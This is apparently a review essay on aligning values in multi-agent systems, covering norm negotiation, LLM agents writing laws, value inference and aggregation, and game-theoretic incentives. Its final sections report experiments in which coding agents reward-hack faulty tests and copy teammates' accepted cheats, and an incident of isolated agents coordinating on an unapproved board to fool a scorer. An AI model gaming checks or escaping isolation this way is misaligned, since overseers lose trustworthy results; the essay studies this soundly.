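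This fills the gap in Montes's prediction, because the agents' values affect how they respond to a rule. Designers can vary the policy, the mix of households and the groundings, then compare how well each policy works, what it costs and how acceptable each group finds it. The people who negotiate the real policy can use the results as evidence. The simulated households do not negotiate, so the scheme avoids the risks of letting agents make their own norms. But it also gives up the main attraction of Montes's proposal, since the agents cannot change a norm when conditions change.

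### Bargaining over hospital records

A working program for bargaining over norms has existed since 2021. Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021), in *Nova*, built an agent that negotiates for a hospital, which puts patients' privacy first, against a government agency that puts national security first. In their example, the offers go as follows:

1. The agency asks for its whole staff to have unconditional access to patients' information.
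2. The hospital proposes to prohibit this access.
3. The agency asks for access again, but only when there is a national security case.
4. The hospital keeps that condition and limits access to a single officer.

The agent makes a counteroffer by changing whom a norm covers, what it concerns, the condition under which it applies, or whether it permits, forbids or requires the action. It scores each revision by adding the weights of the values the revision serves and subtracting the weights of those it harms. If the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3, narrowing access from the agency to one officer serves privacy but harms national security, so it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The agent first offers the norms it prefers most, then concedes more as the deadline approaches.

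Sixteen computer science students played the agency against Nova and against a simpler program that made concessions at a fixed rate. Seven had to seek unrestricted access, and the other nine could settle for less. The average of the two sides' scores was 0.50 with Nova in both groups, compared with 0.28 and 0.33 with the simpler program, but neither difference was statistically significant. The second group rated their agreements with Nova significantly higher than those with the simpler program (7.8 out of 10 against 4.6). The test shows that people can bargain over norms with such an agent, but with so few participants and a weak comparison program, it is little evidence of how well the agent bargains.

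Nova also evaluates norms by labels, such as one recording that obtaining consent promotes privacy, rather than by predicting what would happen in the hospital under a new norm. Montes's function makes such predictions but provides no way to bargain, so the two methods would complement each other.

*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) describes negotiation over several conflicting, uncertain ethical values as an unaddressed problem. According to *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026), robots in earlier work could negotiate over their users' ethical preferences, for instance to decide who gets a lift first, but only for two users at a time. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) sets out a broader programme of learning and representing values, ensuring that both agents and systems are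 aligned with them, and explaining behaviour in terms of them.

### Language models as legislators

Agents based on large language models can already draft, debate and vote on rules. In the 2026 experiments, however, they did not calculate alignment from groundings that people had given them. The results are therefore much more relevant to whether agents can govern themselves than to whether they can do so in the service of human values.

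In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had groups of five agents share a simulated fishery for up to twelve rounds. The agents wrote laws as short programs, a checker tested each law, and the group voted. Approved laws took effect automatically. When fish were plentiful, 75 per cent of the groups with laws lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of those without. The difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

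When the fishery could not feed five agents, self-government hardly helped. Only one of 40 groups succeeded, by exiling four of its five members. Rehm counts exile separately from starvation, so a group with one remaining member can still be a success. An agent that used this measure to judge the community's survival would approve of the law that exiled the other four.

The votes also depended heavily on presentation. In a controlled test, the same exile law won 8 per cent of votes when the ballot named the agent it would remove at once, but 55 per cent when the removal would come in a later crisis. In another test, under severe shortage, agents accepted their own removal 91 per cent of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, but 2.5 per cent of the time after reading one about self-interest. These results are a good argument for explicit groundings, because an agent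 that scored predicted outcomes would give a law the same score however the ballot described it, and would count a delayed exile if it looked far enough ahead.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares rules that six agents proposed and voted on with imposed rules that a search program had found in advance. In one game, each agent received 10 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which grew by half before the agents divided it equally. On a scale that combined productivity, survival and harm, the imposed rules scored 0.47 and the agents' own rules scored 0.38.

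The researchers then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter. The imposed rules still required everyone to contribute all 10 tokens, which now destroyed wealth. The imposed rules scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for the agents' own rules and 0.51 for no rules. The agents could see that the game had changed and made rules to suit it, whereas norms calculated in advance cannot adjust to such a change.

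The agents were weaker on enforcement. The imposed rules had them spend tokens to punish low contributors, but no group proposed this in 30 runs across three games. Some groups proposed a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions, but their rules generally relied on voluntary compliance. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with rules found by a search and letting the agents amend them.

Laws may achieve little without enforcement, even when agents write their own. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes Emergence World, a simulated town where agents made laws and could report crimes, but the reports had no effect. A town of ten agents running on the Grok model lost all of them within four days, while a town running on Gemini kept all ten despite conflict and destruction of property towards the end. Since neither town enforced its laws, the difference probably came from the agents.

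### Wrong guesses and hard bargains

An agent that wants to make acceptable offers has to know what others value, but this is hard to infer from their behaviour. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) studied this problem with simulated players who propose how to split a sum of money and get nothing if the other player refuses. Different priorities among values and norms can produce the same offer. For example, someone who offers half may care about fairness or may just be following custom. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem with machine learning, which could replace the beliefs about Bob that Montes wrote into Alice by hand.

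If Alice misjudges Bob in a negotiation, he can refuse and make a counteroffer, and she learns from it. A mistake does more damage when she uses her estimate in place of his consent, for example because he is absent or has no vote.

Accurate estimates create a different problem, because Alice can use them to concede as little as possible. Suppose she offers a draw in which Bob becomes announcer only one time in ten. By the same calculation as before, her total is 3.52 and his is 0.40. Both do better than under the default rules, so Bob gains by accepting if he can't hold out for more, but the offer is much worse for him than an even draw. Agents that value equality may resist such a deal, but under Alice's grounding of equality it scores the same as an even draw, because either way one fisher ends up with 10 and the other with 5.

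Bob could also lie about what he values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that agents running on language models make commitments to one another based on their values, so that others can predict how they will behave in situations that no contract covers. But it leaves open how to stop agents that "falsely claim principled commitments". Reputation would discourage lying among fishers who meet every day, but much less in an open system where an agent can leave and return under another name.

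Voting does not remove these inequalities. In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026), an agent judges a norm by whether its outcomes meet the agent's minimum standard for each value. The paper warns that majority rule tends to suppress minorities. It proposes that the group take account of the people a policy harms, but adds that this may not be enough to correct imbalances of power. In the residential home, a company that supplied most of the robots could outvote all the others.

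### People set the goals, agents write the norms

Montes and her co-authors say that their approach gives humans complete control over the meaning of values, but this does not give humans control over norms, because every grounding leaves something out. Suppose the robots ground health in nutrition and find that residents eat better when they cannot snack between meals. The robots might agree to lock the kitchen all afternoon, which no resident would have agreed to, even though every robot was following the goal its owner gave it.

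The home could require the residents' committee to approve each new norm, with the robots' scores as evidence. This would keep people in charge but slow the adaptation that makes self-government attractive. As a compromise, the robots could change minor norms, such as the order in which they use the kitchen, while the committee would still have to approve any norm that restricts residents. Someone would still have to decide which norms are minor, and a robot could not safely make that decision alone.

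Self-government also weakens one of the main arguments for norms in open systems. A host relies on norms because it cannot inspect the agents that enter, but if those agents write the norms, their unknown makers influence the rules as well as the agents' behaviour. Self-governing agents still need someone to count votes and apply the results. In Emergence World, one party runs every agent and the program that applies the rules. *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that agents from different organisations often have no such party that they all trust.

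*Law in Silico* (2025) describes a simulated society in which one component collects disputes and revises the law, another judges violations and a third sets penalties. This separation stops agents from voting directly on their own cases, but all three components run on language models, so people still do not make the decisions.

Designers can also set limits that no vote can override. Rehm did this for the fishery's accounts, where the checker rejected any law that would create or destroy savings. The checker had no similar rule about exile, so a majority could exile any member.

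## Whose values are built in

The first difference between the agent-level and system-level approaches is how they handle disagreement about values. A companion robot that serves one resident can follow that resident's values, however unusual they are. If one resident puts pizza before health and a neighbour does the reverse, their personal robots can order different dinners. A kitchen rule applies to everyone in the building, including residents who disagree about what matters most, so whoever writes it needs a single answer.

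The agent-level approach loses this advantage when people have to share the result. If a robot cooks one pot of soup for the whole dining room, everyone gets the same amount of salt, just as they would under a rule. A personal robot can also affect people it doesn't serve, for example by recording a conversation with a visitor. In both cases the designer has to find out what several people value and then combine the answers.

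### Value inference

Liscio (2023) describes a framework for this work, known as value inference, which has three steps:

1. **Identification** finds the values that matter in a particular setting. For a rule about reporting missed meals, these might be health and privacy.
2. **Estimation** works out each person's value system from what they do and the reasons they give.
3. **Aggregation** combines the individual value systems into one for the group.

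Mistakes in one step carry into the next. For example, if nobody lists privacy in the first step, the later steps will produce a consensus that leaves it out, however carefully people's views are counted.

Liscio argues that computation alone cannot identify people's values, because people find them hard to reason about and often leave them unspoken. Liscio therefore wants the process to help people notice their priorities and how these change with context. A program could show residents what it has inferred about them and let them say whether it is right.

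### Learning one agent's values

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method for the estimation step that first learns the groundings of the values and then the weights an agent gives them.

A choice between two car routes shows how scores and weights combine. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway totals −5.4. The driver therefore takes the motorway, even though it is slower and they care more about efficiency.

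The weights depend on the units of measurement. If the designer measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would halve, and the same weights would favour the city route, with −4.6 against −4.8. Comparing two people's weights therefore makes sense only if both use the same grounding.

The method learns the groundings from experts, who judge how much better one sequence of actions serves a value than another. Observing good behaviour would not be enough, because if an expert always chooses the first of three actions, an observer learns nothing about which of the other two is better. The method learns the weights from observed behaviour, by searching for weights that would lead a rational agent to act in the same way.

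The researchers tested the method on two simulations. In Firefighters, agents in a burning high-rise weigh professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). In Roadworld, drivers on a map of 714 Shanghai road segments care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Accuracy is the share of randomly chosen pairs of action sequences that the learned model ranks the same way as the true one.

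| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for each value | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Accuracy with learned groundings and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy with learned groundings and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

The weakest result was for a driver who gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program estimated 0.148 for sustainability, 0.405 for comfort and 0.447 for efficiency. Fast roads in this simulation also save fuel, so both sets of weights lead to the same routes, and observing the driver for longer on these roads could not distinguish them. The error is harmless if the program only has to predict routes, but if the city used the estimates to decide on a low-emission zone, it would count this driver as a mild supporter.

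These accuracies also depend on ideal conditions. The comparisons contained no errors, the simulated agents acted consistently on fixed weights, and the program was given their complete policies instead of a sample of their behaviour. People would provide far fewer and less consistent comparisons.

### Learning the values of a society

Some of the same researchers later studied whole populations. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) describe a program that learns one grounding for everyone and sorts agents into groups with similar priorities. Each group gets its own weights and its own policy.

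Every agent compares pairs of action sequences, once for each value and once overall. The program then learns to act, querying the agents about the behaviour it is trying out. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used a smaller version of Firefighters and a driving simulation called Multivalued Car.

| | Firefighters | Multivalued Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents | 15, with 5 value systems | 28, with 14 value systems |
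| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Agents' overall preferences reproduced | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Agents' judgements on each value reproduced | professionalism 96.7%, proximity 95.1% | achievement 88.6%, safety 88.3%, comfort 74.8% |

The extra questions made a large difference. An earlier version of the program, which learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, reproduced 91.5 per cent of overall preferences in Firefighters, but policies trained on its groundings scored zero on a standard measure of quality, compared with 40.5 for policies trained on the true groundings. A grounding can match people's judgements in most of the cases they have seen and still be a terrible guide to action, because an agent that maximises it will search beyond those cases.

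The groups are less distinct than they appear. In the driving test, the value systems of the two most similar groups disagreed on about 4.4 per cent of comparisons, less than half the average rate at which agents disagreed with their own group's value system (about 9.2 per cent). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that two groups sometimes ended up with the same policy, and that in Firefighters only 47 per cent of the groups' policies were among the best possible compromises between the values.

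An average can also hide one badly represented person. With 28 agents, getting one agent's preferences entirely wrong would lower a program's average by only 3.6 percentage points.

Both studies assume that people broadly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. The researchers consider this reasonable in medicine, where practitioners share an understanding of principles such as autonomy. It is a poor assumption for privacy if some residents take the word to mean secrecy and others take it to mean control over who knows what about them.

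### Combining value systems

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) offers an aggregation method that allows people to disagree about how well an action serves a value and about which values matter more. Each person scores actions from −1 to 1 for each value, as in Serramia and colleagues' labelling. These scores may differ because, for example, wearing black to a funeral shows respect in Western cultures, while some Asian cultures favour white. Each person also compares the values in pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 means indifference.

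The method first combines the judgements and then the comparisons. If r_i is person i's answer to one question and w_i is that person's influence, the group's answer is the number x that minimises

Σ w_i |x − r_i|^p.

The parameter p, which is at least 1, determines how heavily large disagreements count. At p = 1, the method minimises the total distance between the group's answer and each person's own. Lera-Leri and colleagues call this the utilitarian solution and associate it with the majority. As p grows, the largest distances dominate the sum, and at p = ∞ the method minimises the distance for the person furthest from the group's answer. They call this the egalitarian solution, which protects the worst-off.

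Suppose three residents, Ana, Ben and Clara, have equal influence and must decide whether the home's robots should report missed meals. They agree that reporting promotes health by 0.6 and sets privacy back by 0.6, but they weigh the two values differently. Ana gives health a weight of 0.2, Ben 0.3 and Clara 0.9, and each person's weights for health and privacy add up to 1. If h is the group's weight for health, reporting scores 0.6h − 0.6(1 − h), and the home adopts the rule if the score is positive.

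| p | Group's weight for health | Total distance from the residents | Largest distance | Score for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 (the median) | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0.47 (the mean) | 0.87 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.38 | +0.02 |
| ∞ | 0.55 (halfway between the extremes) | 0.95 | 0.35 | +0.06 |

The home rejects the rule if p is 1 or 2 and adopts it if p is 3 or more, with the switch at about p = 2.5. The decision changes even though everyone's views on health, privacy and missed meals stay the same.

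At p = 1, the result is 0.3 whether Clara gives health a weight of 0.4 or 1, so the strength of her view makes no difference. At p = ∞, Ben has no effect, and neither would a hundred more residents who agreed with him. Differences in members' influence are also ignored, so if the members were countries weighted by population, Malta's view would count for as much as Germany's.

The "worst-off" person here is the one who disagrees most with the result. That person need not be poor, ill or vulnerable; Clara, for example, may be in good health. Protecting whoever disagrees most also rewards exaggeration. If Clara claimed that only health mattered to her, the group's weight on health at p = ∞ would rise from 0.55 to 0.6. At p = 1, neither she nor Ana would gain by overstating her view.

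### When a majority loses

A consensus on values can also lead to a decision that most people oppose. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, point out that a group can either work out each person's overall view and then combine those views, or combine everyone's views on each value and then combine the results across values. Plain averages give the same result either way, but other methods may not.

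Suppose the three residents now weight health and privacy equally, but disagree about what reporting does for each.

| | Effect on health | Effect on privacy | Overall (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Clara | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Median | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

On balance, Ana and Ben favour reporting, so it would win a vote by two to one. But the medians for the two values are 0.2 and −0.6, which average −0.2, so a system that followed the medians would reject reporting. Lera-Leri's method works value by value, and at p = 1 it uses these medians. Its majority solution therefore reflects the majority view on each value, which may not be the majority view on the rule itself.

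A home with only one rule to settle would do better to let the residents vote. A combined value system is more useful when a program must make many decisions that nobody has time to vote on, although some of those decisions may go against what most residents would have chosen.

### More than one agreement

A single consensus may represent nobody. Suppose half of a group rates wearing black to a funeral at 1 for respect and the other half rates it at −1. The mean is 0, which implies that the colour does not matter, although neither half believes this.

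*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a population form several agreements. People state their judgements and weights, and how far they are willing to move from them. The program links two people if their value systems are close enough for both of them. It then moves each person's position step by step towards those of the people they are linked to, while also pulling it back towards where it started. It cuts a link when an agreement would take someone beyond their limit. People who remain connected end up with a shared value system.

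The pull is stronger for values that people care about more. In one example, two friends both rate the safety of a private car at 3 out of 7, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. Moving the group's rating by one point carries a penalty of 1 / (1 − 0.6)² = 6.25 for the first friend and about 2 for the second.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on data from a public consultation and from the European Values Study, a large survey. It gave individuals substantially higher utility, meaning closeness to their own starting points, than existing methods did. Part of this gain is to be expected, because several agreements can be closer to people's starting points than a single one. The method also favours stubborn people, who can set narrow limits and leave others to compromise.

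Having several agreements works well if each group can live by its own. In the example of four friends deciding how to travel, one who prefers a private car could drive while the other three share. The residential home could likewise run separate mealtimes with different rules, but it cannot have two policies on whether robots may film a corridor that everyone uses.

### Norms for groups with different values

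Some norms bind everyone but treat groups differently. Riad and colleagues designed their Norm Alignment and Optimisation model (NOA) with such norms in mind. It searches for good compromises between values.

Riad and colleagues examined what happens in their tax society when each of five values in turn is given priority. The government holds equality, the middle group holds fairness, and the richest, second-richest and poorest groups each hold one of the other three. The second-poorest group has no values, to represent citizens without strong views.

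| Value put first | Equality (−1 to 1) | Richest group's share of all wealth | Poorest group's tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government: equality | 1.00 | 20% | 1% |
| Middle group: evaders end up poor | 0.76 | 32% | 0.1% |
| Richest group: a large share of wealth | −0.60 | 99.9% | 98% |
| Second-richest group: large gains | −0.49 | 86% | 0% |
| Poorest group: a low tax rate | −0.23 | 65% | 0% |

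The table leaves out the scores for the middle group's value because the printed scores reach 7 on a scale that should end at 1.

The last row shows that a group can get exactly what it asked for and still do badly. The poorest citizens pay no tax, but the richest fifth owns 65 per cent of the wealth. The poorest would be far better off under the government's solution, which taxes them at about 1 per cent and leaves everyone with nearly equal wealth. The value they stated reflected their interests poorly, and giving it priority did not correct this.

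NOA assumes that the government knows each group's values, that all members of a group share them, and that the group's values never change. But because values are assigned by wealth group, citizens' values change when they become rich or poor enough to switch groups. A citizen who lost a fortune would stop wanting the rich to own more and start wanting low taxes for the poor. Such aims are closer to interests than to values in Schwartz's sense, which people hold across situations. NOA also assumes that every group has equal priority, which citizens might dispute.

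### The argument from pluralism

Tzeng and Dignum argue that value alignment should be approached through multi-agent systems because people's values differ, conflict and change. An agent aligned with one set of values has no way to handle a dispute between the people it affects. For example, one user of a social network may find a sarcastic joke funny while another finds it offensive, and a moderator should consider both users' values. Researchers on multi-agent systems already study how agents with different aims negotiate and coordinate. Tzeng and Dignum compare this to urban planning, in which residents, developers and campaigners respond to a draft and the planner revises it.

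The frame also suits values that people pursue over time. Someone who cares about the environment may drive to work in a storm and make up for it by leaving the car at home at the weekend. A system that judged each trip separately would register two changes in this person's values in a week. Values that suit one society may not suit another. Agents designed for an individualist culture might look after their own users and rely on the system to produce a good overall result, which people in a more collectivist culture could find unacceptable.

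This is a strong argument against building a single, permanent set of values into every agent, but a weaker one for the claim that a multi-agent system can resolve the disagreements it represents. Such a system can give Ana, Ben and Clara an agent each, but it still needs a rule for combining their views, and the choice of rule determines whether the robots report missed meals. Those who prefer p = 1 think that the larger number should prevail, while those who prefer p = ∞ think that nobody should have to live too far from their own convictions, which is itself a disagreement about values. Tzeng and Dignum accept this point and call aggregation "fundamentally a normative and social choice problem".

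People can also disagree about whose values to count. Tzeng and Dignum list direct users, those who deploy the system, everyone it affects, the majority of society, vulnerable groups and policymakers. The residents alone might reject the reporting rule, but a group that also included staff and families might adopt it. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, which concerns language models, argues that projects with a collective approach can still fall short of democratic legitimacy, because there are many more possible pluralistic values than their designers recognise.

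Voting on the aggregation rule only partly solves the problem, because that vote also needs a rule. But groups do agree on procedures when they disagree about results, especially if they choose the procedure before they know whom it will favour. A designer can also calculate the outcome under several rules. If the outcome is the same under all of them, the group can act without settling the dispute. If it changes at p = 2.5, as it does for the three residents, the designer should tell the committee, because no moral principle favours 2.6 over 2.4.

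In this case, the home could simply let each resident decide whether robots may report that resident's missed meals, so Clara's would be reported and Ana's would not. A system-level norm would protect the choice, and the robots would apply each resident's own values. This would not work for cameras in the corridor, because Ana cannot keep her privacy there if the robots film everyone for Clara's safety.

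## Whether alignment at one level carries over to the other

Once the home has settled whose values count, its managers could buy only considerate robots, or they could write good rules and let in any robot. The first, agent-level approach relies on good agents making a good system, while the second, system-level approach relies on good rules working whatever the agents are like. In a simple game, we can calculate when each assumption holds, but experiments with language-model agents suggest that the game leaves something out.

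### Two robots in one kitchen

Suppose two robots from different makers cook for different residents. After cooking, each can clean the kitchen or leave the mess. Cleaning costs a robot time, and a dirty kitchen slows down whoever cooks next. The numbers show how well each robot serves its own resident:

| | B cleans | B leaves the mess |
|---|---|---|
| **A cleans** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A leaves the mess** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

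This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each robot gets more by leaving the mess, whatever the other does. Two robots that care only about their own residents therefore get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

A designer working at the agent level could program each robot to weigh the interests of the other's resident as well as its own resident's. Let A's score be its own payoff plus w times B's. If B cleans, A scores 3 + 3w by cleaning and 5 by leaving the mess, so cleaning scores higher when w is above 2/3. If B leaves the mess, A scores 5w by cleaning and 1 + w by leaving it, so cleaning scores higher when w is above 1/4. If both robots have weights above 2/3, each cleans whatever the other does, even without a kitchen rule.

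Moderately good values may not be enough to make both robots clean. A robot with a weight of 1/2 scores 5 by leaving the mess for a robot that cleans, and only 4.5 by cleaning too. But it scores 2.5 by cleaning up after a robot that doesn't, and only 1.5 by adding to the mess. Each of two such robots therefore scores higher by doing the opposite of the other. They may settle into one always cleaning and the other never cleaning. They could also each clean at random two-thirds of the time, but then both would clean only 44 per cent of the time.

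Excellent values in one robot don't protect its resident from the other robot. If A has a weight of 1 and B has a weight of 0, A always cleans and B never does, so A's resident gets 0 and B's gets 5. A has no reason to stop, because by its own standard a total of 5 is better than the total of 2 that would result if it did. But B's resident gets the whole benefit. A more cautious robot could clean only for robots that had cleaned before, but then its good behaviour would depend on which other robots were in the building.

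A designer working at the system level fines robots for leaving a mess and does not change their weights. If the expected fine is f, a selfish robot gets 5 − f by leaving the mess for a robot that cleans, compared with 3 if it cleans, so it does better to clean when f is above 2. If cameras catch half of all violations, the fine itself has to be above 4.

The two methods can also share the work. A robot with weight w cleans whatever the other does if f > 2 − 3w, which gives these thresholds:

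| Weight on the other resident | Expected fine must be above | Fine at 50% detection must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no fine needed | no fine needed |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| −1/3 | 3 | 6 |

A weight of 1/3 is too small to make a robot clean on its own, but it halves the fine the home needs. The last row describes a robot whose maker profits when a rival's robot does badly. A more spiteful robot would require an even larger fine, so no single fine works for every robot. The managers also can't read a visiting robot's weights.

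Whether a fine works also depends on how likely a robot thinks it is to get caught. A fine of 4.5 deters a selfish robot that puts the chance at 50 per cent, because the expected cost is 2.25. If the robot puts the chance at 40 per cent, the expected cost is 1.8 and it leaves the mess. A cooker that stays off until the kitchen is clean would work on all these robots, if a sensor can recognise a clean kitchen.

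The calculation treats w and f as independent, so neither a fine nor seeing another robot go unfined for a mess changes how much weight a robot gives to the other resident. This assumption is doubtful for agents that run on language models.

### Where a language model's values are

A designer can edit the numbers for health and wealth in Cranefield's robot, but a language model has no such place for values. Its developer trains it on examples and ratings, sometimes guided by a written code of conduct, and the result is spread across billions of parameters. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, a survey by Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model and a "harness" running in a loop of planning, acting and checking. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and access to information. A system of agents adds shared resources, such as programs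 that verify results, and mechanisms for assigning tasks and resolving conflicts.

Most of the instruments in earlier designs have a rough counterpart here:

| Level | Instrument for language-model agents | Closest older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Training on rated behaviour | Learning from an ethical reward |
| Agent | A code of conduct used in training | Groundings and priorities written by a designer |
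| Both | Rules in the instructions an agent receives | Norms that an agent can read and reason about |
| System | Roles, such as author and reviewer | Position rules in an institution |
| System | Permissions for tools, files and websites | Regimentation |
| System | Tests, reviews and audits | Monitoring and sanctions |

Written instructions belong to both levels because whoever runs the system writes them and because they work only if the model's training makes it follow them. Permissions don't depend on training in this way, since an agent without access to a file cannot read it, however its developer trained it.

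Feng and colleagues, writing about how agents get work done, point out that a system of capable agents can still lack clear responsibilities and coordination. In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a survey of more than 200 publications, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue something similar about values. In their view, aligning one model mainly means training it with human feedback, but aligning a group of agents is an organisational problem of shared norms, interaction and structure. They give the example of agents that manage a city's traffic and worsen inequality by putting efficiency before fairness.

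The "levels" in the survey's title are levels of values. Macro values, such as safety, are universal. Meso values belong to a country, culture or industry, and micro values to a particular organisation. The survey leaves out the values of individuals. Higher levels constrain lower ones. This scheme helps a designer decide which values apply, but not where to build them in. For example, a developer can train a model to be safe, and a hospital can also make it safer by restricting what it may do.

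Their comparison with twelve earlier surveys shows how little the two literatures overlap. Eight of the surveys cover methods for aligning models, two cover the organisational structure of agent systems, and none covers both.

### The same model in different surroundings

One way to test alignment at the system level is to keep the agents the same and change what surrounds them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that any correct solution would fail. Its instructions were not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer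 the test expected.

Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code. The system automatically marked code accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it failed. The table gives results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, from several of the experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with an empty record | 6% |
| Alone, but told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 44% |
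| A teammate's cheat in the record, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The agents in the third row had no teammate to copy. Even so, one sentence about how the system accepted work raised cheating from about one agent in fifteen to almost half, although the instructions still banned cheating. The sentence accurately described the system's rule, which accepted the wrong code.

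The written rule therefore conflicted with the one built into the automatic check. Once the record showed that cheating had been accepted, most agents followed their teammates' example. In multi-agent systems terms, a convention had displaced a norm. Designers who rely on rules need to examine what their checks reward as well as what their instructions forbid.

A selfish robot in the kitchen stops making a mess once the expected fine is high enough, but two-thirds of the agents in the audit row copied a cheat even after reading that a teammate had lost its acceptance and received a penalty for it. In a matching group that saw no audit line, 96 per cent copied it, so the line had some effect. It didn't state how likely an audit was or how severe the penalty would be, and an explicit threat might have worked better.

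Rejecting a cheat at the outset also prevented only some of the later cheating. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations for the general pattern. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, and the record also shows them how to cheat, since it contains code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. That code stays in the record even when the cheat is rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

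The 34 per cent figure is hard to interpret, however, because the article gives no rate for agents that worked under the same reviewer and saw no cheat. Some of the 59 might have cheated even without an example. Apart from the agents working alone, two groups in the table had no teammate's work to copy, and they cheated at rates of 6 and 44 per cent, depending on their instructions about acceptance. The audit experiment is better evidence that rejection has a limited effect, because its groups differed only in the record they saw.

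### Warnings and networks

Other changes to the agents' surroundings worked much better. In an experiment where the record didn't mark any code as accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate's cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, naming the faulty test and the rule, 12 of 80 cheated, and after two warnings only 2 did.

A warning's effect depended on when and where it appeared. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unmarked, but 82 per cent did if the record showed it as accepted. A note in the record explaining why an honest agent had stopped work made almost no difference. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before acceptance. Both are changes to the rules, but the second also requires agents willing to warn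 the team.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing marked its code as accepted. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 per cent at the end. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

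On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The evidence that cheating spreads through a large network therefore comes from one problem, and something about the task can apparently prevent it altogether. On a second problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work in the record, the cheating rate was 70 per cent for agents that had been shown an accepted cheat and 32 per cent for the rest. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. This suggests that replacing agents between tasks could protect a system, provided that the notes don't pass on the cheat.

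Every task in the study was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often a first cheat occurs in ordinary use. Incidents outside the laboratory don't settle that question either. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have encouraged them without being the original cause. Vaid's comparisons avoid this problem because the experimenter decided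 which agents saw a cheat.

### Different models under the same rules

Vaid also ran the opposite experiment, keeping the surroundings fixed and changing the model, by showing records with different numbers of accepted cheats to three OpenAI models.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

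With no cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 did best, though its lead over gpt-5.6-terra could be due to chance. After one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated far more often than gpt-5.6-terra. Even the ranking of models in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

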